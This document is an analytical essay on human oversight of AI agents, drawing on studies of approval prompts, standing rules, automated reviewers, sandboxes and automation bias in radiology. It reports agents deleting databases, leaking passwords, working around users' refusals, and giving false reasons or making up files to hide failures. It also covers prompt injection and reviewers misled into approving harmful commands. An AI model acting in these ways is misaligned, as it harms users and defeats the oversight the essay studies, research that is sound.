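Approving actions one at a time gives the user a specific decision to make, but it produces a great many prompts. Claude Code also lets users approve a whole plan. In plan mode, the agent reads the project and writes a plan, and it normally can't edit the code until the user accepts. The user can edit the plan, send it back with comments, or accept it. When they accept, they choose whether to review each edit or leave the work to auto mode.

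Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans, and takes this as a sign that people examine plans more carefully. They may well do so, but the two figures aren't comparable as measures of care. Most commands are safe, so even a perfectly attentive user would approve nearly all of them. The button for rejecting a plan reads "No, keep planning", so rejecting a plan is the normal way to ask for a revision. Neither figure shows how often users catch bad prompts or plans, because nobody has counted how many were bad.

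Approving a plan also leaves many of the agent's actions undecided. A plan to "remove obsolete files" doesn't specify which files the agent will delete, so something still has to check the individual commands. One compromise is to ask for approval at a few points during the task. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end, when an early error may already have ruined the later steps.

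Standing rules reduce the number of prompts further because one decision covers every later action of the same kind, but they can easily cover too much. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Many of these rules allowed any command that starts a general-purpose language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. Auto mode ignores such broad rules. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI noticed the same habit among its own staff.

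Users also create rules unintentionally. If they answer "don't ask again" when Claude Code prompts them to approve a shell command, it saves a rule that applies to future sessions in the same project. Wang and colleagues point out that each such click expands the agent's permissions, and that nothing in current products reduces them again.

A rule may also cover less than the person who wrote it thinks. Claude Code compares the rule with the text of the command, so a rule against one form of a command can miss the same command written another way. Anthropic warns that these rules are not a security boundary. Rules written in everyday terms, such as "never delete anything", would suit more people, but software then has to work out which tools delete things. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built a classifier for this purpose.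 In a simulation, "never" rules that used the classifier failed to block 14% of the tools they should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others.

### Anthropic's trial with planted commands

To measure whether people catch dangerous prompts, researchers must know which prompts are dangerous. Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about their approvals. In each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

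The testers rejected the planted command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. This is the catch rate used earlier for the weaker refund reviewer, though an employee checking refunds might do better or worse. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat.

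Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a person approved, and that people rejected six that the check allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Person rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both a tester and the automated check would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6%), just over half a percentage point more than the check alone. The testers would have added little because they caught only 5% of the commands that the check missed, compared with about 15% of those it blocked.

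The decline during a session fits *approval fatigue*, in which people who face one prompt after another stop paying attention to what they approve. The trial may exaggerate the problem because testers had no code of their own to lose, and someone working on their employer's live database might read more carefully. Each tester also faced only one planted command, so the trial couldn't measure whether people become more alert after catching one. Anthropic doesn't report how often testers rejected safe commands, and the cost rule can't be applied without that rate of wrong overrides.

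Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. The company took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts whose owners had agreed to this use of their data, and had a model grade the harm in each. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm, comparable to deleting records from a live database, that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. In auto mode the share was 2.4%. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The comparison also leaves out sessions that weren't flagged. If the safety systems flag harmless sessions more often in auto mode than in manual mode, auto mode would look safer than it is.

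Attackers can also hide instructions in material that an agent reads, a technique called prompt injection. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence of how much the automated check helps, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded without it. The benefit of review is clearer in the results for OpenAI's Codex, a rival coding agent, where 19% of attempts succeeded with full access and no review, compared with about 6% with automated review.

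The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that automated review is better than asking people to click OK every few steps, but objects that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. If an agent proposed ten such commands and the review missed each one independently with a probability of 11%, the chance that at least one would run would be 69%. Willison worries more about prompt injection than about accidental damage by the agent. For example, a third-party package's instructions could present a harmful program as an ordinary setup step, which a reviewer could hardly recognise from the command. He wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's results, and would rather run agents that have no access to data or tools that could do damage.

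Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems (the ones that customers depend on) by hand. This seems at odds with its own trial, in which people caught 13.6%. The advice makes sense if people review much better when they check only a few changes and know that each one matters than when they have already clicked through 50 prompts. That is plausible, and the higher catch rate early in a session supports it, but even then people missed five in six. The trial had no group that reviewed only a few important changes.

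### Yan's study of everyday tasks

Yan tested people who reviewed fewer and simpler prompts. In August 2026, 113 US residents from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its assigned tasks. The other seven went beyond those tasks and included buying a $25 airport lounge pass, posting publicly about the trip and reading the user's private messages.

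One group of participants approved or denied every action. In a second group, a model allowed some actions and sent the rest to the participant. The third group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Approval of every action | Automated review | Standing rules |
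|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Oversteps blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts about oversteps that people approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjustment, the share of oversteps blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower under standing rules than under approval of every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It was also 14.5 points lower than under automated review, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. All three groups let most of the necessary actions through.

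The rules did badly mainly because most of them left the decision to the participant. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 oversteps that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked, and "allow" rules had let through the other 15. Every action involving private information was an overstep, so a "never" rule for these actions would have blocked only oversteps. Participants couldn't know that in advance, and 23 of 35 chose "ask" for these actions.

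It is less clear why people with standing rules approved so many more of the oversteps they saw. Part of the reason may be selection, since the people most opposed to an action had already blocked it with a "never" rule and got no prompt. But even if everyone who got no prompt would have refused, this group would still have approved 54% of all its oversteps, compared with 40% and 46% in the other groups. Perhaps people who have just set rules assume that whatever reaches them is fairly safe, but Yan's study can't test this. Participants in all three groups reported feeling about equally in control.

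Yan recruited some of the standing-rules group later, without random assignment. Among participants recruited earlier, the gaps were larger, at 25 and 19 points.

Under automated review, the model sent all seven oversteps to the participant, so the 53.9% measures people's decisions rather than the model's. If the model had blocked everything it flagged, as Claude Code's classifier does, it would have stopped every overstep, but also three necessary actions, including booking the ride to the airport. Asking the participant avoided those wrong blocks but let nearly half of the oversteps through.

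Even so, participants in the first two groups blocked 54% to 60% of the oversteps they were asked about, compared with 13.6% for Anthropic's testers. The participants had at most 18 prompts, and supervising the assistant was their only task. Their prompts were in plain language, such as "Read your private messages", whereas Anthropic's testers had to interpret a command. Seven of the 18 actions were oversteps, so participants also had reason to expect them. If anything, the figures understate how careful participants were, because most allowed one overstep that plenty of people would welcome, a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Excluding that call, the group that decided on every action blocked 68% of the oversteps.

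No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time, and one comparison in Yan's study gives reason not to rely on them too much. Automated review removed harmless prompts, which raised the share of oversteps among the remaining prompts from 39% to 70%. People still didn't block more of them. Filtering may help more when dangerous prompts are rare, as they were in Anthropic's trial, but this is untested.

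Yan suggests that before people choose an "ask" rule, software should show them how often it will interrupt them. The software could also detect repeated approvals, for example of messages to the same person, and propose a narrower rule for the user to confirm. Confirmation is important because people may approve the same thing repeatedly out of fatigue.

### How programmers answer, and what "no" covers

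Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default; respondents could choose more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent.

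These figures are self-reported, and the low catch rate in Anthropic's trial is a reason to doubt the 48%. The survey is more useful for showing which requests people examine closely. Of the respondents, 77% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% at requests they didn't expect, but 98% were more willing to grant read access than other kinds. That is sensible for preventing deletion, but it doesn't prevent leaks, because an agent has to read data before it can leak it.

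About 62% of the practitioners also said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% would never give it full administrator rights. Yan's participants, a different group, were less firm in practice, which suggests that "never" rules are not easy to write. Only 10 of 35 set "never" for private information. When the assistant asked for something to which they had answered "never" in a questionnaire before the task, they approved it in 24 of 56 cases.

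A further problem is that an agent may respond to a refusal by looking for another way to do the same thing. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex. After a while the agent stopped asking and continued working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was respecting the refusals. Often the user does want the agent to find another way. Trębacz and colleagues report that in OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable alternative after more than half of its automated reviewer's refusals. But someone who refuses to let an agent open a file of passwords probably doesn't want it to look for the passwords elsewhere.

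Salerno and colleagues therefore recommend separate answers for refusing one action and for ruling out a whole approach. Claude Code partly makes this distinction. A plain "no" in the main conversation stops the agent, while a "no" with a comment lets it continue with the comment as guidance. Users can also type a limit such as "don't push" (don't send code to the shared server), and the classifier will block actions that violate it.

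A typed limit can be lost, however, because the program condenses a conversation that becomes too long and may drop the message that set the limit. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of agents misusing access to files, and in 28 of them an instruction had dropped out of the agent's working text. For a limit that must hold, Anthropic recommends a "never" rule, which the program enforces whatever the conversation contains.

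### Restricted environments and undo

Zhong and colleagues collected reports dated February 2024 to March 2026, covering 13 agent products. They include confirmed accidents, demonstrated attacks and weaknesses that hadn't yet caused harm. Agents had overwritten source code, erased home folders and leaked passwords. Of the cases with a known outcome, 40% involved damage that nobody could fully repair.

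Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, an approval prompt appeared but didn't show what the action would do. (Some reports fall into both groups.) For example, approving a routine-looking request to run a setup script authorises everything in the script, which even an attentive reviewer can't see from the prompt alone.

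Public reports can't show how often approval fails, since people rarely write about a prompt that worked. They do show that some reviewers tire of approval prompts and others can't see what an action will do. Fewer prompts might help the first group, but the second needs better information, which the next section covers.

Designers can also reduce the need for approval by limiting what an action can affect. A *sandbox* is a restricted environment in which a program can reach only certain files and network addresses. By default, Codex works freely inside a sandbox and requests approval when it needs to go outside. In Auto-review mode, a separate AI agent answers those requests. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that this mode changes only the reviewer, not the sandbox's limits.

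Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. With manual approval, the user would have had to review all 720 requests.

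Those numbers measure convenience more than safety, because they don't show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. In a separate test, the reviewer refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which agents exceeded their instructions, close to the result for Claude Code's check in Anthropic's trial. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers have misled the reviewer into approving harmful commands, and that it is never shown what happens inside the sandbox.

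Sandboxes have other weaknesses. An agent can still destroy the files inside, and a badly drawn boundary may include something valuable. In July 2025, an agent from the company Replit deleted a production database, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a sandbox that gave the agent access to live systems during development work. But a tight boundary blocks legitimate tasks such as running tests. Many products then offer to rerun the failed command outside the sandbox, which brings back the approval prompts. Zhong and colleagues found that these repeated offers lead users to switch the sandbox off.

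Another approach is to let the agent work on a provisional copy and have the user approve the changes later. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that holds an agent's changes aside until the user accepts them. After each command, the agent gets a list of the files that changed and can go back to an earlier state. At the end, the user reviews all the changes together and makes one decision based on what the commands did, instead of having to guess the effects of each command beforehand.

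YoloFS was tested with Claude Code on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command secretly did damage, such as deleting source files during a routine cleanup. In eight tasks, the agent noticed and reversed the damage itself. In the other three, it accepted the changes as normal, but the user could still have rejected them. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS needed 0.4 user interactions per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code with manual approval, and nearly all tasks succeeded either way.

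The test projects had at most 41 lines of code, so unexpected changes were easy to spot. A script answered the prompts, and nobody measured whether a person would catch the three remaining problems in the final review. People could review a long list of changes at the end of a working day as inattentively as they answer a stream of prompts.

Undo also works only for changes that stay within the system's reach. YoloFS can restore a deleted file, but it can't take back a password that an agent has sent to a stranger, and the refund agent couldn't recall a bank transfer by restoring its files. YoloFS therefore still asks for approval before an agent opens files in sensitive locations, and if nobody answers in time, it refuses access.

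## What the reviewer sees and is able to change

By the time the refund agent sends a case to an employee, the developer has already decided what appears on the employee's screen, in what order, and which buttons are below it. Experiments, most of them with radiologists, show that some of these details change how many errors a reviewer catches.

### How wrong suggestions affect reviewers

Most review screens show the AI's answer next to the case. This invites *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of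 the other 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The comparison covers only right and wrong suggestions, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without any. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the system was simulated.

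A University of Nottingham study published in July 2026 did include readings without AI. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers first worked unaided, then six weeks later used a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, gives the results for 60 cases. In the 14 cases where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. The readers also looked at these images slightly less intently when using the AI.

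In another 14 cases the AI had marked something harmless, and the readers' specificity improved from 21% to 39%. One explanation is that readers can examine a marked spot and dismiss it, but have no mark to question when the AI misses a cancer. Practice could explain some of the improvement, since every reader did the unaided round first, but it can't explain the drop.

An AI's false alarms mislead some reviewers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in a blood vessel) on brain scans. When the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated only 23% of the scans unremarkable, compared with 63% without the AI. Very experienced readers rated the same share unremarkable with and without the AI.

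If the refund agent highlights suspicious details in a claim, the main danger is probably a fraudulent claim with no highlights, because an employee who has learned to look for highlights may look less closely at everything else.

Even so, reviewers often do better with AI than without it. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) describes an experiment in which 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. With AI support, the radiologists detected cancer more accurately and spent more time on areas that contained real lesions, with no evidence that they took longer overall. A shop that hid the agent's assessment entirely would lose this kind of help.

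### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

One compromise is to hide the AI's answer until the reviewer has recorded their own. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested this in *Who Goes First?* (2022) with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist looked at X-rays of 40 dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's answers from the start. The other eight made a provisional diagnosis first and could revise it once the AI's answers appeared.

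When the AI flagged a finding, the radiologists who saw its answers from the start also reported the finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who made their own judgment first. The difference came from less serious findings. For findings that need immediate care, the rates were 67% and 65%, perhaps because radiologists look hard for these whatever the screen shows.

Judging first made the radiologists more independent, but largely because they then ignored the AI. When the AI disagreed with them, they revised only 5% of their diagnoses, although it was more accurate than they were (94% against 90%). Fogliato and colleagues separately analysed the findings with the most reliable answer key. When the AI was wrong about these, radiologists who judged first were right 66% of the time, compared with 62% for the others. When the AI was right, those who judged first were right 94% of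 the time, compared with 96% for the others. With so few participants, these small differences could be due to chance, and overall accuracy was about the same in both groups.

A 2026 experiment led by Filippo Pesapane at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan gives less support to having reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's rating. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. When the radiologists saw the AI's rating first, they followed it in 36.1% of the altered cases. When they judged first, they gave up a correct rating for the AI's wrong one in 33.9%.

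This is hard to reconcile with the veterinary radiologists, who almost never changed their minds. The difference may come from the task, since moving a borderline image by one category seems like a reasonable second opinion, while the veterinary radiologists had just given 33 yes-or-no answers and would have had to revisit them. Neither experiment was large enough to settle whether judging an image before seeing the AI's answer protects reviewers when the AI is wrong.

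Having reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's result also creates a useful record. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends storing the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision. A hospital can then count how often clinicians changed a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's result, and how often the reverse happened.

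### Explanations and confidence scores

The way a screen presents a confidence score can matter more than the score. In the experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, every finding had a percentage score, and those scored at 60% or higher also had a red triangle. Radiologists who saw the AI's answers from the start reported 20% of the findings that it scored at 55–59%, but 48% of those it scored at 60–65%. The scores in these two ranges are close, so much of the jump probably came from the triangle. Among radiologists who judged before seeing the AI's answers, the rise was smaller, from 25% to 40%. If a developer adds a warning icon to the refund agent's screen, the cut-off for the icon will therefore probably influence which claims employees refuse.

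An AI's output sometimes makes reviewers more confident without changing their decision. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reassessed mammograms with AI and gave reasons for any changes. They changed ratings for various reasons, including that the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked. When only their confidence changed, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. A reviewer who becomes more confident for that reason hasn't checked anything new.

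An explanation should at least give the reviewer something to check. Pesapane's team tested heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the AI. With heatmaps, the radiologists followed the AI's altered ratings in about 18% of cases when they saw the AI's rating first and 17% when they judged first, roughly half the earlier rates. This is encouraging, but the radiologists always used the heatmaps in the last of three rounds, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The researchers also created the errors by altering ratings, whereas a model's real mistake may come with a heatmap that looks as convincing as its rating.

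*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, finds mixed results for highlighting regions of an image and more consistent benefits from showing examples. In one study of 16 people, showing similar past cases improved accuracy, particularly for specialists. In another, with 10 people, accuracy improved when the screen showed evidence for and against a diagnosis. The review suggests that such displays make clinicians compare alternatives instead of just looking at a highlighted area. The study judged strongest in the review, with 118 people, tested counterfactual explanations, which show how an image would have to differ for the AI to give another answer. These scored better than highlighted regions on measures such as trust and satisfaction, but people can be satisfied with an explanation and still miss the AI's error.

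In Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos's *To Trust or to Think* (2021), explanations did very little to expose errors. The analysis covered 199 online participants, who had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in each photographed meal and replace it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements, with figures for flavour and carbohydrate. In a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate, so it suggested replacing something else.

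Anyone who compared the list with the photograph could have seen that an ingredient was missing. As with the missed cancers in Nottingham, the clue was something absent from the AI's output. Participants who got the suggestion and explanation straight away chose the right ingredient in 8% of these meals, compared with 49% for people working without AI. Some participants also saw a confidence percentage when the AI was uncertain, but this made no significant difference.

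### Making the reviewer think first

*Cognitive forcing* is a deliberate obstacle that makes people think before they accept a suggestion. Buçinca and colleagues tested three versions on the same meals. Depending on the version, participants had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion, choose for themselves before it appeared, or wait 30 seconds for it. The results didn't differ significantly between the three, so the table combines them.

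| | No AI | AI with an explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance, but participants still did much worse when the AI was wrong than people who had no AI. The two groups with AI did about equally well overall, so the forced group must have done slightly worse when the AI was right. The averages imply that it succeeded on about 67% of those meals, compared with 72% without forcing.

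Forcing therefore raised the catch rate, but probably also the rate of wrong overrides. By the earlier cost rule, this is a good trade for the shop if a fraudulent payment costs much more than wrongly refusing an honest customer's refund, but not if the costs are similar.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64). They also trusted and liked them slightly less, though those differences could be due to chance. These ratings are a poor guide to safety, because higher trust and liking were associated with worse performance when the AI was wrong.

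The veterinary radiologists disliked the extra step more. Those who judged first found the AI useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group, though this gap was not statistically significant. They also gave the AI a lower rating for making them faster, 2.5 out of 7 compared with 4.2. Yet they took no longer, with a median of 139 seconds per image compared with 152. An employer that hears complaints about a slow review screen should time the reviews before removing the step.

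### Effects, sources and differences

Judging first can't help if the screen leaves out the facts that would reveal an error. Approval prompts for coding agents often show a command without its effect. For the refund agent, a useful screen would show the employee that €60 will return to the customer's card and that the customer will keep the kettle, instead of showing the instruction the agent would send to the payment system.

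The screen should also show the evidence itself, because an AI's account of its own work can be wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites studies in which agents gave reasons that hadn't driven their actions, or made up files to hide a failure. It also cites research on experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. If the refund agent writes that a photograph shows a cracked kettle, the employee needs to see the photograph.

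However, more evidence means more reading. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use software agents, points out that each additional aid has to balance understanding against the user's workload. A short summary that links each claim to its source would let the employee check doubtful claims without opening every source.

For longer work, Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting the agent finish a logical unit and then showing the result as a *diff*, which displays only what has changed. The reviewer can judge related changes together and doesn't have to reread the rest. But a diff doesn't show changes the agent missed. If the agent updates the shop's returns policy in English and forgets the German version, every change on the screen may be correct. Reviewers are bad at noticing what an AI has left out, so the screen should also list what the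 agent was supposed to change.

Incident reports and interviews with developers show what goes wrong when reviewers lack this information, but they don't measure how many more errors reviewers catch with it.

### What the reviewer can do

A reviewer might be able to accept an output, edit it, reject it, ask for more information or pass the case to someone else. People infer what their job is from the actions available to them, so offering all five is not necessarily harmless. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) saw this in workshops with 12 psychologists and computer scientists, all experienced at grading. The participants had 20 minutes to check 82 student answers that an AI had graded, less than 15 seconds per answer.

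Most participants started grading every answer themselves, which they later called inefficient and frustrating. When they designed their own screens, two of the four groups left out the accept and reject buttons for individual answers, because deciding on each answer would draw people back into grading. One of these groups also separated finding errors from fixing them. Another idea was to let reviewers ask the AI to regrade an answer but not let them change the grade themselves.

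In Baum and Laux's terms, removing the accept button replaces a gate with a switch, since the AI's grade stands unless someone objects. This leaves reviewers time for borderline cases, such as students who narrowly failed, but errors in answers nobody opens will stand. Removing the power to edit is riskier, because a reviewer who knows the right grade would have to hope the AI produces it on the next attempt.

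Faas, Kerstan and colleagues identified four needs from the discussions: to understand one's role, to understand the AI, to make a meaningful contribution, and to have contact with other people and the AI. They combined these with a psychological model of good work to produce twelve points for designers to consider.

| Quality of good work | What the designer should consider |
|---|---|
| Stimulation | Variety of skills; a meaningful contribution |
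| Mastery | Understanding the AI; understanding one's role; feedback on progress and impact |
| Autonomy | Choice of when to review; choice of how to review |
| Relationships | Contact with other reviewers; with the people affected; with the AI |
| Tolerable demands | A manageable workload; a clear division of tasks between reviewer and AI |

These points can conflict. For example, some participants wanted to discuss grades with the AI as if it were a colleague, but giving the AI a friendly character might make reviewers more willing to accept its mistakes.

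Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, tried such ideas in a real job. For three months they followed eight tutors on a university statistics course in which 159 students used an AI learning assistant. The tutors read the students' conversations with the assistant and wrote feedback on its behaviour. After two months the researchers added features to the screen, including filters for choosing conversations, a page for sharing them with other tutors, comments on the tutors' feedback, and a way to message students. They also revised the assistant's instructions once, using the tutors' feedback.

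The tutors most valued the filters and the shared page. The filters let them avoid some of the repetition. Before the changes, one tutor complained of having only two options, and another worked around this by referring some cases to teaching assistants. Most tutors felt a greater sense of mastery after the changes, but they were still unsure whether their feedback made any difference.

The tutors also disagreed about what the assistant should do. One noticed that what they had treated as a problem in one conversation seemed to be the opposite in another. A screen can show reviewers where they disagree, but, as Faas and colleagues argue, someone responsible for the system has to choose the standard. The tutors had only about three weeks with the new features, and the researchers studied how the work felt, not how many errors they caught. More satisfying work may keep reviewers attentive,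 but this study can't show that it does.

Escalation needs as much thought as editing. Fogliato and colleagues asked the radiologists in their study when they would want a colleague's opinion. When radiologists had reported a critical finding that the AI hadn't flagged, those who saw the AI's answers from the start wanted a second opinion 22% of the time, compared with 9% for those who made their own judgment before seeing them. The estimates are rough, partly because some radiologists never asked for one, but they suggest that people who have already committed to an answer may be less willing to seek help.

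A system can also require escalation. In a child welfare example that Fogliato and colleagues cite, a hotline worker needs a supervisor's approval to dismiss a call about a child at high risk of removal from home. The rule guards against the most dangerous mistake, but it also makes correct dismissals harder. The shop would create a similar imbalance if it made employees write a reason for rejecting the agent's proposal but let them accept it with one click.

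### Whether oversight weakens the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that better screens solve only part of the problem, because overseeing agents wears down the abilities it requires. A user has to pursue their own goals, follow the agent's fast stream of plans and actions, and judge each request as an expert would. People can't keep this up, so they fall back on quick habits. As the agent takes over more work, they also get less practice and lose track of what is happening, which leaves them least prepared when something unusual goes wrong. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation.

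The last step of the argument is that if a company treats users' approvals as a sign of success in training, tired users will reward whatever is easiest to approve. Future agents may then produce more confident summaries and simpler-looking plans, and reviewers will examine them even less.

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add friction at important moments, for example by asking "what evidence would change your mind?" before an approval. They want employers to schedule breaks, rotate staff and have them regularly do the underlying work without AI.

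The paper offers no new data, and existing evidence supports some steps better than others. The evidence is strongest on fatigue, where Anthropic's testers caught fewer planted commands as a session went on. But a night's sleep might reverse that drop, so it doesn't show a lasting loss of ability. The automation bias experiments don't show one either, because the radiologists misled by a wrong suggestion still had their skills.

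As evidence of lasting harm, Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on users' own reports and on a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither measures whether overseers catch fewer errors after months in the job. Studies of doctors who lose skills after working with AI, covered in a later section, are more direct evidence. The statistics tutors' sense of mastery mostly did not grow in the first two months, but it rose after the changes, and some said that reviewing had taught them things they could use elsewhere.

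The proposed remedies also have weaker support than the paper implies. It says that recording one's own view first prevents anchoring, but the radiologists in Pesapane's study recorded theirs first and still adopted the AI's wrong rating in a third of the altered cases.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because authorising an agent's actions is harder than judging a search result and agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The Nottingham readers' long experience didn't protect them, though their experience was in reading mammograms rather than working with an AI. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that better tools and explanations help but can't make up for exhausted or unqualified reviewers. That seems right, although the heatmap result suggests that explanations may do more good than they allow.

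The remaining objection is that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They answer that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training on people's preferences can't achieve it alone, since people tend to prefer fluent, agreeable answers. They would use approvals for training only after checking them against an independent measure of how well people had reviewed. In the statistics course, the lecturer similarly wanted to establish the quality of the tutors' feedback before it changed what students saw, so the feedback reached the assistant only once. This protected the students from poor feedback, but it also helps explain why the tutors doubted that their reviews mattered.

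## Watching a running system and taking over

An approval prompt makes an agent wait until somebody answers, which many systems can't do. A car on a motorway has to keep steering while a person thinks, and a shop with thousands of refunds a day may not want every customer to wait for an employee. The usual alternative is human on the loop, where a person watches the system live at what Baum and Laux call a switch. Unlike a reviewer whose case is waiting, this person has to decide quickly as well as correctly.

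### The time condition

To prevent a harm, the person must notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do, and do it. These steps have to fit into the time available:

t(notice) + t(understand) + t(decide) + t(act) < T

T is the time from the first sign the person could have seen to the last moment when stepping in still helps. That moment comes before the harm, because brakes need time to stop a car and a bank needs time to cancel a payment.

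If a driver needs five seconds to take over a car travelling at 30 metres a second (108 km/h), the car covers 150 metres before the driver is in control. Hard braking then takes roughly another 64 metres. If a broken-down lorry comes into view 200 metres ahead, the car will still be doing about 50 km/h when it hits the lorry.

If an AI agent issues an irreversible command every two seconds and a person needs 20 seconds to stop it, the agent will complete ten commands first. A faster model makes this worse because it issues more commands in the same 20 seconds.

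The average takeover time is a poor basis for a design. In Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton's *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), 26 drivers in a simulator took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control when the car asked them to in non-emergency conditions. If a car gave drivers only the average time before it reached a hazard, the slowest would not yet be ready to take over.

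Designers can sometimes lengthen T instead of hurrying the person. If the shop waits an hour before paying each refund, an employee has that hour to cancel it. If the agent may issue only one irreversible command a minute, at most one gets through while the person is reacting. Both measures slow the agent down, and neither is possible for a car that is already moving.

### Why people watch badly

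The classic account is still Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983), which is about industrial plants and aircraft. Bainbridge observed that designers automate a job because they think people are unreliable, then leave people to watch the machine and do the parts the designers couldn't work out how to automate.

People are bad at monitoring a running system. Bainbridge relied on experiments by Norman Mackworth, who began studying the problem for Britain's wartime radar operators. For two hours, participants watched a pointer move round a dial in small steps and had to report the occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half hour. Bainbridge concluded that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display on which very little happens for much more than half an hour.

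Anthropic's testers developed approval fatigue because they had too many prompts to answer, whereas a person watching a reliable system has too little to do. This problem grows as the system improves. Someone who sees a fault every two years, rather than every ten minutes, has almost no reason to keep looking.

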